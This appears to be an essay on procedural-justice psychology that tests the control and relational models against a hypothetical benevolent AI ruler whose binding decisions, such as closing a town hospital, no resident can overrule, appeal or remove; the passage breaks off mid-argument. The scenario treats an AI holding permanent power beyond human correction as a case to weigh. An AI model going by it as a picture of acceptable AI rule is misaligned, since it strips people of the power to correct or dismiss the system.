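# Whether a benevolent AI ruler could be legitimate by respecting people who have no control over it

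## The two models and the ruler they are applied to

Procedural justice is the branch of social psychology that studies how people judge the way an authority reaches a decision, apart from what it decides. Its best-known result is that people care a great deal about process, even when the outcome goes against them. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) reports that researchers have replicated this finding in lawsuits, policing, tax collection and workplaces across North America, Europe and Asia. Psychologists disagree about whether people care about process because they want influence over outcomes or because they want signs of respect, even-handedness and goodwill from whoever decides. If they want those signs, they might accept an authority that gave them, even if none of them could influence it.

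The respectful ruler, a hypothetical AI, is a hard test of that implication. It makes binding decisions for a political community. It decides in people's interests, hears everyone and treats everyone with respect, but nobody can overrule or remove it.

Suppose the ruler is thinking of closing a town's small hospital because a larger one forty minutes away would save more lives with the same staff. The ruler first listens to every resident for as long as they want to talk. Then it closes the hospital and explains why to each resident, responding to the points they raised. The residents have no vote and no appeal, and they cannot replace the ruler.

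The example assumes that the AI rules this well; whether a real one would is a separate question. Even if the closure is the right decision, the residents might still resent how the ruler made it, and the two schools of psychologists would explain that resentment differently.

### Control, voice and the signs of respect

Much of the vocabulary comes from a 1975 book and a 1978 article in which the social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker compared ways of settling disputes by who controls what. *Decision control* is the power to determine the decision. *Process control* is the power to determine what evidence and arguments reach the decision-maker. MacCoun describes how much of each the parties have under four procedures. Parties who bargain with each other keep both. Parties who go to a mediator give up some process control but can still refuse the deal. In an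 idealized adversarial trial, of the kind familiar in England and the United States, the parties present the evidence and a judge or jury decides. In an idealized autocratic procedure, an official investigates and decides, and the parties have neither kind of control.

In a town, unlike a dispute between two litigants, decision control takes the form of a vote, a veto, a requirement of consent, or the power to remove the decision-maker afterwards. The residents in the hospital case have none of these, but it is less clear how much process control they have. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, points out that Thibaut and Walker meant the term to cover investigation and discovery as well as the presentation of evidence. A resident who could commission her own study of ambulance times, and oblige the ruler to work from it, would have a lot of process control. If she can only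 speak, she has *voice*, an opportunity to state her views to the decision-maker.

Researchers often treat voice and process control as the same thing. *Procedural Context and Culture* (Lind, Tyler and Huo, 1997), for example, equates voice with what Thibaut and Walker had called process control. That does little harm in a trial, where the people who speak also bring most of the evidence. It could mislead in the hospital case, because the ruler can let people speak as much as they like and still choose for itself which facts to look for. Voice also differs from *consideration*, which requires the authority to take what people say into account, because a ruler could let everyone speak and then ignore what they said.

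The remaining terms name things that people may look for in an authority besides control over it. *Standing* is a person's recognised status as a full and valued member of a group. An authority conveys it, according to Lind and colleagues, by treating a person with the dignity and respect that a full member would expect. *Trustworthiness* is the authority's perceived good intentions toward those it decides for, including its willingness to consider their needs. It concerns motive and leaves competence aside, so a well-meaning ruler with bad data would still have it. (By 1997 these psychologists preferred "status recognition" and "trust in benevolence" for the two ideas, but the older words are shorter.)

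*Neutrality* is even-handed decision-making based on facts and consistent rules. Lind and colleagues emphasise a full, open and accurate assessment of the facts. The concern with consistency goes back to the psychologist Gerald Leventhal, who published six criteria for a fair procedure in 1980. They include similar treatment across people and over time, and the procedure's ability to keep out favouritism. *What Is Procedural Justice?* (Tyler, 1988) presents Leventhal's criteria alongside Thibaut and Walker's two kinds of control.

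In the hospital case, the ruler might show respect for standing by giving the night cleaner the same attention as the chief surgeon. It might show neutrality by applying the same threshold it used for another town's hospital the year before, and trustworthiness by asking, unprompted, how the dialysis patients will get to their appointments.

### Two explanations of why procedure matters

Thibaut and Walker founded the *control model*, on which people value fair procedure because it gives them influence over outcomes. MacCoun calls their reading instrumental: fair procedures matter because they produce fair results. Thibaut and Walker did not expect everybody to want control over the decision itself. As Sevier reconstructs their argument, in most legal disputes whatever one party gains the other loses, so the parties will never agree that any one solution is correct, and somebody else has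 to decide. The parties can still control the information, and a party who knows her own circumstances better than the judge does can use that control to move the outcome in her direction. *Procedure* (LaTour, Houlden and colleagues, 1976), which Thibaut and Walker co-wrote, predicted that people would prefer a procedure more, the more it gave disputants control over the evidence and a third party control over the decision. In its original form, then, the control model is compatible with an authority that has the last word, which people accept for the sake of a settlement while judging the procedure by the influence it leaves them.

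The hospital closure fits awkwardly into this scheme because it involves both kinds of conflict that Thibaut and Walker distinguished. They separated conflicts of interest, which are about who gets what, from cognitive conflicts, in which everyone gains from finding the true answer. Scientific inquiry was their model of a cognitive conflict, and they recommended leaving such questions to an investigator who controls both the evidence and the decision. How many lives the closure would save is a cognitive question. Who should bear the longer drive is a conflict of interest, for which they wanted the affected parties to control the evidence. For mixed cases they proposed two stages, one to settle the facts and another to settle the division. A follower of Thibaut and Walker might therefore let the respectful ruler run the mortality statistics alone and still object to how it handled the rest.

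The psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler introduced the *relational model* in a 1988 book and extended it to authorities in general in a 1992 chapter. On this view, people value fair procedure because of what it shows about their standing and about the authority's neutrality and trustworthiness. The argument starts from a dilemma. As MacCoun summarises it, belonging to a group brings rewards that nobody could get alone, but it means ceding control to others, who may then neglect, exploit or exclude the person who ceded it. People therefore look for evidence of where they stand, and decision procedures provide some. Since an authority often represents the whole group, Lind and colleagues argue, people treat their relation to the authority as an indicator of their relation to everyone else. The resident at the hearing learns something about the hospital, but also whether her community counts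 her as a member. Voice matters on this account too, because asking for a person's opinion treats them as a member.

The two models rest on two general accounts of human motivation, which Tyler and Smith (1995), in *Social Justice and Social Movements*, call social exchange and social identification. In the first, people come to care about justice because they want to maximise their own gains. The second holds that people use their dealings with others to work out who they are and what they are worth. Most people presumably do some of both. The models differ on how much of the concern with procedure each motive explains, which is hard to tell from an ordinary hearing because speaking up there is both a chance to change the result and a sign of belonging.

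Neither model was developed for a ruler like this one. The early work dealt with courts, and later studies covered other authorities, including the United States Congress. Tyler studied Congress in *Governing Amid Diversity* because Congress deals directly with conflicts of interest. But a higher court can reverse a judge, and voters can remove a member of Congress. People who tell a researcher that they accept such an authority may be relying on those safeguards without mentioning them, so applying either model to the respectful ruler is an extrapolation.

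### What it means to have no influence

The phrase "people cannot influence the ruler" could mean three different things. It could mean that they have no decision control, so they cannot block the closure, reverse it or dismiss whoever ordered it. It could mean that they have no *informational influence*, which is the chance to change the decision-maker's mind by speaking, without any power to compel a change. Or it could mean that they have no voice at all.

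Suppose a nurse tells the ruler that the road to the larger hospital floods every winter, and that the estimate of ambulance times leaves this out. She has no decision control, because she cannot force the ruler to do anything. But a ruler that wants to save lives has every reason to redo the estimate, and it will keep the smaller hospital open if the new figures favour doing so. Her remark would then have settled the matter. A benevolent ruler that listens therefore deprives people only of decision control. They keep their voice, and they keep informational influence for as long as they know things that the ruler does not.

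| How the town's hospital closes | Decision control | Informational influence | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents debate the closure and then hold a binding vote | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The ruler hears residents and then decides | No | Yes | Yes |
| The ruler decides and then hears residents | No | No | Yes |
| The ruler closes the hospital without a hearing | No | No | No |

The middle rows matter most for the dispute between the models. A ruler that hears people before it decides still gives them some influence, which is part of what they want according to the control model. If the town accepted its decision, a defender of either model could therefore cite the result as support. A ruler that hears people only after making up its mind is a clearer test between the models, because the hearing then offers respect but no influence. An AI might be in much the same position without any bad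 faith if it already knew everything the residents were going to tell it.

### Being accepted and being entitled

Even if the town accepts the closure, the ruler may have had no right to order it. *Perceived legitimacy* is people's belief that an authority is entitled to decide and that they ought to obey it. An authority has *normative legitimacy* if it is actually entitled to rule, whatever people believe.

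Psychologists study perceived legitimacy. In *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, Tyler and a co-author define procedural justice as the study of people's subjective evaluations of procedures. According to MacCoun, Tyler's interest in legitimacy follows the sociologist Max Weber's idea that a government can govern effectively without tyranny and coercion if people regard it as legitimate. Sevier notes that Thibaut and Walker's theory deals with the design of institutions, not their legitimacy.

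Philosophers and legal theorists study normative legitimacy. Solum (2004), in *Procedural Justice*, asks how people can regard themselves as bound by a legitimate authority's judgment when they believe, or even know, that it is wrong. Part of his answer for civil courts is that rights of participation are essential to the legitimacy of adjudication. No survey could confirm or refute this claim. If Solum is right, a court that decided a case without hearing one of the parties would presumably lack legitimacy even if that party was content.

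So a ruler can have either kind of legitimacy without the other. A town might be furious about a closure that the ruler had the right to order. It might also happily obey a ruler that had no right to rule, and MacCoun raises a similar worry when he writes that a taste for respectful treatment leaves people open to manipulation and exploitation. Some philosophers would say that the respectful ruler *dominates* the town even if the residents are satisfied, meaning that it can interfere in their choices without having to answer for it, whether or not it ever misuses that power.

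### A sum for keeping the claims apart

Several claims about the respectful ruler are easy to mix up, and a small piece of arithmetic helps to separate them. Let acceptance run from 0, where nobody in the town thinks the ruler entitled to decide, to 1, where everybody does. Then write:

acceptance = c·C + s·k·S + n·N + t·T

The capital letters stand for how much control the residents think they have (C), how respectfully they think the ruler treats them as full members (S), and how neutral (N) and trustworthy (T) they think it is, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The small letters c, s, n and t are weights that add up to 1 and measure how much each of these matters to people. In a pure control model c is 1, while in a pure relational model c is 0 and the weight is divided among s, n and t.

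The factor k, also between 0 and 1, applies only to standing and records whether the source can convey it. The relational model is the reason for including k. Smith and colleagues (1998) write that people look for information about themselves in how *important group representatives* treat them, and Huo, Smith and colleagues (1996) tie the effect to identification with the group that empowers the authority. A person learns little about her place in the town from the courtesy of someone who represents nobody. So k is close to 1 if residents see the AI as speaking for their community, and close to 0 if its politeness, however great, means no more to them than a recorded apology on a telephone line.

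For a ruler that behaves perfectly, S, N and T all equal 1, and the amount by which acceptance falls short of 1 reduces to two terms:

shortfall = c·(1 − C) + s·(1 − k)

The first term is the part of the shortfall that comes from the ruler being beyond people's control, and the second is the part that comes from its respect not counting. An invented example shows why they should be kept separate. Suppose the residents of two towns can speak but cannot vote, so C is 0.5, and k is 0. In the first town, people care mostly about control (c = 0.7, s = 0.1), so the shortfall is 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.45. In the second, they care mostly about standing (c = 0.1, s = 0.4), so it is 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45. The towns are equally discontented, but a binding vote (C = 1) would cut the shortfall to 0.10 in the first and only to 0.40 in the second, assuming the vote did not change k.

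This sum is a bookkeeping device that nobody has estimated, and there are reasons to doubt that anyone could estimate it in this form. The terms may overlap. *The Role of Resource and Relational Concerns for Procedural Justice* reports, from a study in El Salvador, that trust, neutrality and standing affected judgments of fairness partly through people's interest in what they stood to get, the motive the control model emphasises. The weights probably also vary with the setting. Lind and colleagues reasoned that trustworthiness should count for more when a third party holds power over the outcome, and the respectful ruler holds all of that power. The sum also treats C and S as separate quantities, but residents might take the lack of a vote as an insult in itself, in which case a low C would lower S.

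## What each model predicts about a ruler nobody controls

Both models need extra assumptions to predict how residents will respond to the respectful ruler. With those assumptions, the control model predicts that they will reject it because they have no control over it, though one version predicts acceptance. The relational model predicts that they will accept it because it treats them perfectly.

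### What Thibaut and Walker would object to

Thibaut and Walker set out their theory most fully in their 1978 article, *A Theory of Procedure*. In Sevier's summary of the theory, the aim in conflicts of interest is justice rather than truth. For these conflicts, Thibaut and Walker proposed that a third party make the decision, to avoid deadlock, and that the two sides control the evidence.

If the parties could overrule the third party, the deadlock would return. So a follower of Thibaut and Walker would accept the ruler having the last word on the hospital, but would object to who controls the evidence. That objection could be met without giving residents a vote if they had the right to commission their own studies and question the ruler's mortality figures, and if the ruler had to base its decision on the resulting record.

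An early experiment fits this reading. In *Decision Control and Process Control Effects on Procedural Fairness Judgments* (1983), Allan Lind and two colleagues put 119 undergraduates into apparent conflicts with other students. They varied how much the students could influence the content of the hearing (process control), whether the decision bound them, and whether they won. The students thought the procedure was fairer when they had more process control, whether or not the decision was binding. Tyler cites the experiment as evidence that only process control matters.

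Thibaut and Walker's theory still doesn't cover two features of the respectful ruler. First, the ruler has the last word in every dispute, including disputes about how to run hearings, not just in one case as a judge does. Litigants who think the rules of evidence are unfair can ask a legislature to change them, but the town can ask only the ruler. Second, the theory's third party settles other people's disputes, whereas the ruler itself proposed the closure. If the ruler has no interest beyond the town's good, the conflict is between the residents whom the larger hospital would save and those who would bear the longer drive, and the ruler is a third party after all. If it also wants to save money for its own project, it is a judge in its own case, and the argument from deadlock gives no reason to let it decide.

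### If the residents know that the ruler decides well

Suppose people want control only because it gets them good outcomes. Then control is worth the difference it makes:

value of control = expected outcome if the residents decide − expected outcome if the ruler decides

Suppose, using invented figures, that the town picks the better option 70 percent of the time when it votes, and the ruler picks it 95 percent of the time. A resident who knows this and cares only about outcomes should be glad to lose the vote, because the ruler is 25 percentage points more likely to choose the better option. The same reasoning applies to process control, since she has a reason to supply evidence only while the ruler lacks it.

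This is a problem for the control model, because the sum in the previous section treated c, the weight that people give to control, as fixed. If people value control only as a means to good outcomes, c should shrink towards zero as the residents become surer that the ruler decides well, and the part of the shortfall that comes from lack of control should shrink with it. A purely instrumental control model therefore predicts, like the relational model, that people would accept a ruler they knew to be good. Saying that people want *fair* outcomes rather than favourable ones doesn't solve the problem, since a benevolent ruler can supply fair outcomes too.

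The instrumental case for an individual vote is weak even when the alternative is a mediocre ruler. In a town of ten thousand, one vote almost never changes the result. The town's collective control, rather than her own vote, protects a resident's interests. A resident in a minority that usually loses may do better under an even-handed ruler than under the majority.

People seem to see speaking up as a way to get what they want. In *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014) asked 129 undergraduates to think of uses for a cardboard box and told them that the more creative half would each win five dollars. Some students could then write down why their ideas deserved to win, while the rest wrote about their home town. The students with voice were more confident of winning, by about half a point on a standardised scale, even though giving everyone in a room a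 say could not raise the number of winners. But confidence was almost unrelated to how fair the students thought the procedure was (a correlation of .035). Across two experiments, Hildreth and colleagues concluded that the expectation of winning explains only part of why voice makes a procedure seem fair. The rest of the effect might persist under a ruler whose decisions nobody needed to improve.

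### Reasons to want control anyway

The instrumental argument for giving up control depends on the residents *knowing* that the ruler is good. Suppose they think it 90 percent likely, and that a bad ruler would pick the better option only 30 percent of the time. Under permanent rule, they can expect the better option in 88.5 percent of cases, compared with 70 percent by voting, so they would still hand over the decision about the hospital. But if they could dismiss a bad ruler at once and go back to voting, they could expect the better option in 92.5 percent of cases. The power of removal therefore adds four percentage points, and it would add nothing only if they were certain that the ruler was good.

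So doubt about the ruler gives people a better reason to want the power to remove it than to want a vote on each question. The calculation assumes that the town recognises a bad ruler quickly and never removes a good one by mistake. A town that often made that mistake could lose more than it gained. The calculation also treats every wrong decision as equally bad, which probably understates the case for removal, because a bad ruler could do far worse than close the wrong hospital.

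Residents may also disagree with the ruler about what is good. The larger hospital saves more lives, but a resident might care more about whether her children can be born in the town or her father will have visitors when he is dying. If the ruler considers only the number of lives saved, its accuracy will not reassure her. An instrumental model then predicts that she will want control, but only if she expects the vote to go her way. It also predicts that neighbours who agree with the ruler will not want control.

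The last possibility is that people value control for itself. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, tried to measure this value separately from any gains that control brings. In their experiment, according to an online outline, *Bartling, Fehr, and Herz, “The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights”* (2015), one participant, the principal, wants a task done. She can choose the task and the level of effort herself, or delegate both choices to an agent whose preferences differ from hers. If she delegates, she can require a minimum level of effort.

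The minimum she sets can show how much she values control. Suppose keeping control would earn her 100 points, and delegating would earn her the same if the agent supplied an effort of 60 (these figures are again invented). If she cared only about points, she would delegate at any effort of 60 or more. If she holds out for 75, at which delegating would earn her 115, she is refusing to delegate at efforts that would earn her up to 15 points more than deciding for herself.

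Principals gave up expected earnings to keep control, and Bartling and colleagues report that a large majority of their participants valued decision rights for more than their instrumental benefit. If the same holds for political decisions, c has a positive minimum, and even a ruler known to be perfect might not be fully accepted.

That is weaker than a prediction of outright rejection. Someone who would give up 15 points to keep control would hand it over for 20, so a ruler that decided much better than the town might still win the residents over. The experiment also differs from the hospital case in two ways. The principal held the whole right to decide about her own project, while a resident has a ten-thousandth of a decision about everyone's hospital. And the agent wanted something different from what the principal wanted, while the ruler wants what is good for the resident. People who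 enjoy running their own affairs would not necessarily give up much for a small share in running everybody's.

### What the relational model predicts

On the relational model, voice and control matter as evidence of standing, neutrality and trustworthiness. Once a person is sure of all three, she learns nothing more from having more control. Two authorities that are equally respectful, neutral and trustworthy should therefore be equally acceptable, even if voters can dismiss only one of them. The respectful ruler is as good as an authority can be in all three respects, so the model predicts that the town will accept it.

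Unlike the instrumental argument, this one works even if the residents don't know that the ruler's decisions are good. They might think the closure is a mistake and still accept it as an honest decision by an authority that respects them. But the argument does require them to see the ruler's respect as coming from their community (a k close to 1) and not to take the lack of a vote as a slight.

The relational model also does not predict that people would accept a powerful authority without scrutiny. Lind and colleagues expected trustworthiness to matter more when a third party is powerful, because people attend most to whatever worries them most. A ruler that can permanently impose every result presumably gives them more to worry about than an arbitrator does.

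The two models also make different testable predictions about people who rate an authority equally on standing, neutrality and trustworthiness. If voice matters only as evidence of those three, the correlation between voice and perceived fairness should disappear among these people. If voice matters for the influence it gives, some of the correlation should remain.

### What people say after dealing with an authority

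In the spring of 1984, Tyler had 1,575 Chicago residents interviewed by telephone and analysed the answers of the 652 who had dealt with the police or the courts in the previous year. About half had called the police for help, the police had stopped roughly a third, and the rest had been to court.

Interviewers asked people how much opportunity they had to present their case and how much influence they had over the decision. Tyler combined the two answers into a measure he called representation, then used it and seven other criteria to predict how fair people thought the procedure was. Each criterion's standardised coefficient is the change in perceived fairness, in standard deviations, that goes with a one-standard-deviation change in that criterion when the others stay the same.

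The authorities' effort to be fair had the largest coefficient, .30, compared with .23 for their honesty and .21 for their ethical conduct, which Tyler measured by politeness and concern for people's rights. Representation and the quality of the decision each had a coefficient of .17. So influence mattered, but less than the authorities' motives and conduct.

Of those interviewed in Chicago, 59 percent said that they had had little or not much influence over the decision, and 78 percent called the procedures very or somewhat fair. At least a third must therefore have said both, so many people evidently thought that an authority they could hardly influence had treated them fairly.

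But the study supports the control model more than these results suggest. Among people who had been in a dispute, representation was the most important criterion. Tyler concluded that Thibaut and Walker may have overgeneralised from disputes, which made up only 18 percent of his cases. The hospital closure creates winners and losers in the same town, so it is more like a dispute than a call to report a burglary.

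The question about effort also overlaps with the question about fairness, which inflates the link between them. Someone who thinks a procedure was fair will naturally say that the authority tried to be fair, because the two statements are nearly the same. The measure of ethical conduct is open to a different objection. A 1996 study of nursing-home inspections, also called *Procedural Justice*, argues that politeness differs from ethicality and that respect for rights is the better measure. In Chicago, concern for rights did track fairness more closely than politeness did (.67 against .58). The respectful ruler can be as polite as anyone, but people may still judge it unfair because they cannot enforce their rights against it.

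Lind and colleagues tested the relational prediction more directly. In their first study, 729 students in the United States, Germany and Hong Kong each recalled a real dispute and rated how it had gone. The correlation between voice and fairness fell from .57 to .10 once the researchers held the ratings of standing, neutrality and trustworthiness constant. In their second study, 345 American and Japanese students imagined a dispute and rated four ways of settling it: persuasion, negotiation, mediation and arbitration. The correlation fell from .40 to .03, which is very close to what the relational model predicts.

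How much this counts against the control model depends on what the students were asked. They rated voice partly by whether their views "were considered and taken into account". They rated trustworthiness partly by whether what they wanted "was considered in arriving at a solution", and in the second study a similar question was the only measure of trustworthiness. A defender of the control model could say that having one's wishes considered is informational influence. If so, holding trustworthiness constant removes some of the influence whose effect the analysis was meant to detect, and both models predict a small remaining effect.

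The expected effect of power appeared in both studies. In the first, trustworthiness correlated with fairness at .73 among students who had relied mainly on a third party and at .56 among those who had settled things between themselves. In the second, the correlations were .31 and .20. But only 74 students in the first study had relied mainly on a third party, and they had chosen to. In the second study, students rated persuasion and negotiation slightly fairer than mediation and arbitration (5.05 against 4.71 on a seven-point scale), which hints that they preferred not to involve an authority.

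None of these correlations shows the direction of cause. People might call a procedure fair because the authority respected them, or remember the authority as respectful because they thought the procedure fair. Tyler acknowledges that his data cannot settle this. Lind and colleagues tested a model in which standing, neutrality and trustworthiness affect fairness only through voice, and it fitted the second study's data poorly. That favours their own ordering, but the evidence is limited because the students gave all the ratings at one sitting.

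A worse problem for the respectful ruler is that everyone interviewed in Chicago lived under a government that voters could dismiss. A correlation can show how much something matters only if people differ in how much of it they have. Nobody interviewed lacked this kind of control, so the study could not have detected its effect on whether people thought the police fair, however large that effect was. The low coefficient for representation reflects differences in how much say people had in an encounter with an officer or a judge, so it is little evidence about the effect of having no power over the authority at all.

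### Whether an appeal is worth more when errors are common

A recent experiment bears on the instrumental argument, and because it was randomised, it avoids the question of causal direction. For *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) recruited 1,919 job seekers in the United States. Each person chose eight times between two hiring systems, picking the one they would rather have evaluate them. The researchers varied six features of the systems randomly and independently to measure how much each one affected people's choices.

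The error rate, the share of qualified applicants whom the system wrongly rejected, was 10, 20 or 30 percent. The AI decided alone, screened applicants before a human decided, or made suggestions to a human who decided. The other features were an explanation, the option of a human evaluation from the start (the opt-out), human review after a rejection (the appeal), and an independent audit for bias.

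| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance that a job seeker chooses it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30 to 10 percent | 28.5 |
| AI screens and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Appeal | 15.6 |
| Opt-out | 12.9 |
| Explanation | 12.8 |
| Bias audit | 6.8 |

The main test was whether the appeal became more valuable as errors became more common, as it should if people want an appeal only to correct mistakes. The share of qualified applicants who need an appeal equals the error rate, which ranged from 10 to 30 percent. If the appeal's value rose in proportion to that rate, an average effect of 15.6 points would mean about 8 points at the lowest rate and 23 at the highest, a difference of roughly 15.

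Wang and colleagues found no such rise. They had decided in advance to treat a difference of less than 5 points as negligible, and the change in the value of the appeal was negligible even by a stricter 3-point standard. The values of the opt-out and the audit also held steady. The preference for a human decision was 28.5 points at the lowest error rate and 23.9 at the highest. If anything, it fell where an error-correction account predicts a rise, though the drop did not hold up under a different statistical model.

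This is evidence against a purely instrumental model, in which people have less reason to want recourse as the decision-maker improves. It doesn't settle whether the relational model is right or people value control for itself. A rejected applicant might value an appeal because it treats her as someone whose complaint deserves an answer, or because she likes having something she can do. Either explanation fits the low value people place on the audit, since an audit may make a system fairer but gives no individual anything to invoke. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that people are far more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust it, even when the adjustment is too small to improve the forecast much. That looks more like wanting some control than a concern with standing.

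The instrumental account could still fit these results. Job seekers might have doubted that an appeal would work in a system that made so many mistakes, which would cancel out the appeal's greater usefulness there. Or they might have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate. They were told only whether an appeal was available, not how well it worked or what using it would involve.

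The lowest error rate tested was 10 percent, which still leaves many errors to correct. The instrumental argument about the respectful ruler concerns a decision-maker that people know to be nearly always right, and we can only guess whether the flat trend would continue from 10 percent down to zero. The choices were also hypothetical, the participants came from an online panel, and they could not reject both systems.

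The participants also rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 on a five-point scale, and their intention to apply to employers who use it at 3.24. About 8 percent doubted its legitimacy but intended to apply anyway. People sometimes go along with a system without thinking it is entitled to judge them, so a town's obedience could overstate its acceptance of the ruler. Job seekers who dislike one employer's system can apply to another, and Wang and colleagues say further studies should test whether the pattern holds for people who cannot go elsewhere.

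## Being heard when nothing one says can change the decision

The job seekers valued an appeal about equally at every error rate, but an appeal can still change the result. Measuring what a hearing is worth without any influence requires an authority that listens after making an irrevocable decision. *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990) reports an experiment with such an authority, which is the closest laboratory match to the respectful ruler.

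### A goal the students could not change

The 179 students in the experiment did a work simulation in which the experimenter decided how much each of them had to do. According to MacCoun, the experimenter treated three randomly assigned groups differently. He gave the no-voice group its goal without asking for opinions. He told the heard-afterwards group that its goal was final but that he was interested in their views. After hearing them, he repeated the same goal in "a calm and reassuring tone". He told the heard-beforehand group that a demanding goal was tentative, invited opinions, and then set a goal closer to what the students had asked for.

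| Group | Average rating of procedural fairness (5-point scale) | Gain over no voice |
|---|---|---|
| No voice | 2.43 | |
| Heard afterwards | 3.15 | 0.72 |
| Heard beforehand | 3.70 | 1.27 |

Letting students speak when they could not influence the decision produced 0.72 of the 1.27-point gain, or about 57 percent. The other 0.55 points came only when students spoke before the decision.

Neither model in its pure form predicts this pattern. If people want only influence, the heard-afterwards group should have been as dissatisfied as the no-voice group, since neither could affect its goal. If people want only signs of respect, the heard-afterwards group should have been about as satisfied as the heard-beforehand group, unless students took the late invitation as a sign of less respect. The result supports the respectful ruler more than the control model would suggest, but courteous attention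 raised students' average rating of the procedure only from somewhat unfair to roughly neutral (3.15, barely above the middle of the scale).

The residents have more at stake than the students did. The students had to put up with one unwelcome goal in one session, and it did them little harm. The residents will lose their hospital, and the same ruler will make every later decision. But the residents are better off in one way, because the ruler answers each person's points, whereas the experimenter merely repeated his decision.

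People with more at stake also want to be heard. MacCoun describes a New Jersey programme of the 1980s that sent car-accident lawsuits to non-binding arbitration. Officials expected it to relieve the courts, but it mostly drew people away from private settlements, which fell from 92 to 45 percent of cases. Asked why, litigants most often said they wanted to "tell my side of the story", which they rated as more important than winning or saving money. But they were speaking to an arbitrator who had not yet decided, and they could reject the award and go to trial. The programme therefore shows how much people want a hearing, but not how they would feel about one held after the decision had been made.

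### Why students who had no control felt that they had some

The heard-afterwards group rated their control over the goal at 2.52, compared with 1.68 in the no-voice group, although the experimenter had told them plainly that the goal would not change. A defender of the control model could argue that speaking may have given the students a mistaken sense of influence and so made the procedure seem fair to them.

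The statistics seem to support that reading. Voice accounted for 19 percent of the variance in fairness ratings, but only 3 percent once Lind, Kanfer and Earley adjusted for how much control each student reported. But according to MacCoun, an earlier correlational study by two of them suggested that perceived control did not explain the effect of voice.

The adjustment is misleading, however, if feeling included makes people feel in control. Suppose the experimenter's interest makes a student feel like a colleague, and this feeling raises both her fairness rating and her control rating. Two students who report the same control will then usually feel about equally included. Comparing them removes most of the effect of inclusion, so voice will seem to have very little effect on fairness ratings once control is held constant, even if control itself has none.

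The evidence for the relational model has the same weakness. In the dispute studies by Lind, Tyler and Huo, adjusting for relational ratings nearly removed the effect of voice, just as adjusting for felt control did here. That could easily happen if people who feel well treated rate everything highly, so this kind of adjustment can't settle which model is right.

The two explanations do make different predictions about what would happen over time. If the 0.72 points came from an illusion of control, they should fade as people learn that their comments never change anything. If they came from feeling included, they could last as long as the ruler's attention seemed genuine. Lind, Kanfer and Earley measured the reaction to a single hearing, so they could not tell a lasting effect from a temporary one. (They did worry that authorities could exploit such an illusion.)

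The 57 percent figure has another problem. The heard-beforehand group spoke before the decision, but they also saw their goal become lighter after they spoke, so some of their extra 0.55 points may come from pleasure at having less work. If 0.25 of those points came from the lighter goal, the gain from voice would be 1.02 points, and voice without influence would account for 71 percent of it. But if 0.30 of the heard-afterwards group's 0.72 points came from a false sense of control, only 0.42 points would be left for respect, which is 33 percent of the original 1.27. Both corrections use invented numbers, and the true share could be above or below 57 percent.

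People's judgments of a procedure also depend on when researchers ask. MacCoun cites a 1999 study by Tyler, Huo and Lind in which people choosing a procedure in advance wanted the one likely to get them the best outcome, but afterwards judged it by how well it had treated them. The students rated fairness afterwards, whereas a town deciding whether to install the respectful ruler would be choosing in advance, so it might give influence more weight than the experiment suggests. MacCoun thinks the later judgments may partly reflect people reconciling themselves to what has already happened. But he also reports that Tyler and his colleagues consider them the better guide, because they rest on experience and people overestimate beforehand how self-interested they are.

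Not every audience would react as these students did. MacCoun reports that voice has a larger effect on people who are less tolerant of powerful people acting aloof or arrogant. Such people are more common in the United States and Germany than in China or Mexico. In a more deferential town, people's view of the ruler might depend less on whether it held hearings.

The ruler's confidence could be a greater difficulty. *When Does Voice Have to be More Than Only Listening?* reports two laboratory experiments that varied when people could speak and how confident the leader was. People who spoke only after the decision had more negative emotions and were more willing to withdraw than those who spoke before it, but only when the leader was highly confident. Perhaps they thought a less confident leader might still reconsider. The respectful ruler is nearly always right, so if it is honest about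 its accuracy, it will sound confident. That would make a hearing after the decision look pointless, and a resident who wanted to withdraw would have to leave town.

### Whether a view can count if it changes nothing

Tyler had concluded earlier, in *Conditions Leading to Value-Expressive Effects in Judgments of Procedural Justice* (1987), that people can value the chance to speak even when they have little control over the decision, but only if they believe that the authority considers what they say. MacCoun gives an example of an authority that failed this consideration condition. Members of the Los Angeles City Council visibly ignored a strip-club owner's lawyer while he addressed them, then ruled against his client. An appeals court held that citizens have a right to courteous treatment.

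Later studies also found that it matters who is listening and how. Shapiro and Brett (1993), in *Comparing Three Processes Underlying Judgments of Procedural Justice*, studied people with grievances under procedures that gave them varying control over the outcome. The way the third party carried out the procedure was a key influence on whether they thought it was fair. *When Will Grievants Desire Voice?* (2000) reports two laboratory studies in which how motivated people were to speak up depended on the authority's characteristics. A respectful AI ruler's strength is its courteous attention, at least if people respond to a machine's attention as they do to a person's.

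The consideration condition seems to conflict with a hearing that can change nothing. To consider a view, in the ordinary sense, is to let it bear on the decision. A judge who would rule the same way whatever the lawyers said hasn't considered their arguments, even if she listened to them. If consideration requires that a view could have changed the decision, then it requires informational influence, and an authority that nobody can influence can't consider anyone's views.

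The heard-afterwards group is a problem for that argument. The experimenter had already set the goal when these students commented, so he could not have considered their views. Their fairness ratings were still 0.72 points higher than the no-voice group's. Either the consideration condition is too strict, or the students somehow felt that he had considered their views.

They could have felt this because "consideration" can mean either *attention*, where an authority takes in and understands what a person says, or *weight*, where what the person says could alter the decision. The experimenter offered only attention, and that may have satisfied the students. *Self Appraisal 'Voice' and Perceptions of Justice* (2003) gives this some support. In its two studies, people appraised a written assignment of their own and were randomly promised different amounts of influence over the official evaluation.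 Those who felt that their voice was appreciated also tended to judge the process and the result as more just. But the studies varied only the promised influence and merely measured appreciation, so perhaps people who already thought the process was fair were more likely to feel appreciated.

If being heard requires only attention, the respectful ruler can hear people however firmly it has decided. If people also want their views to have weight, whether the ruler can satisfy them depends on why nothing they say can change the decision.

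Suppose that when the nurse warns the ruler about the flooded road, it already has ten years of road records. Her remark will change nothing. But the flooding may have mattered a great deal, because the ruler put it into the estimate of ambulance times before she arrived. The chance that her speaking changes the decision is the product of two others:

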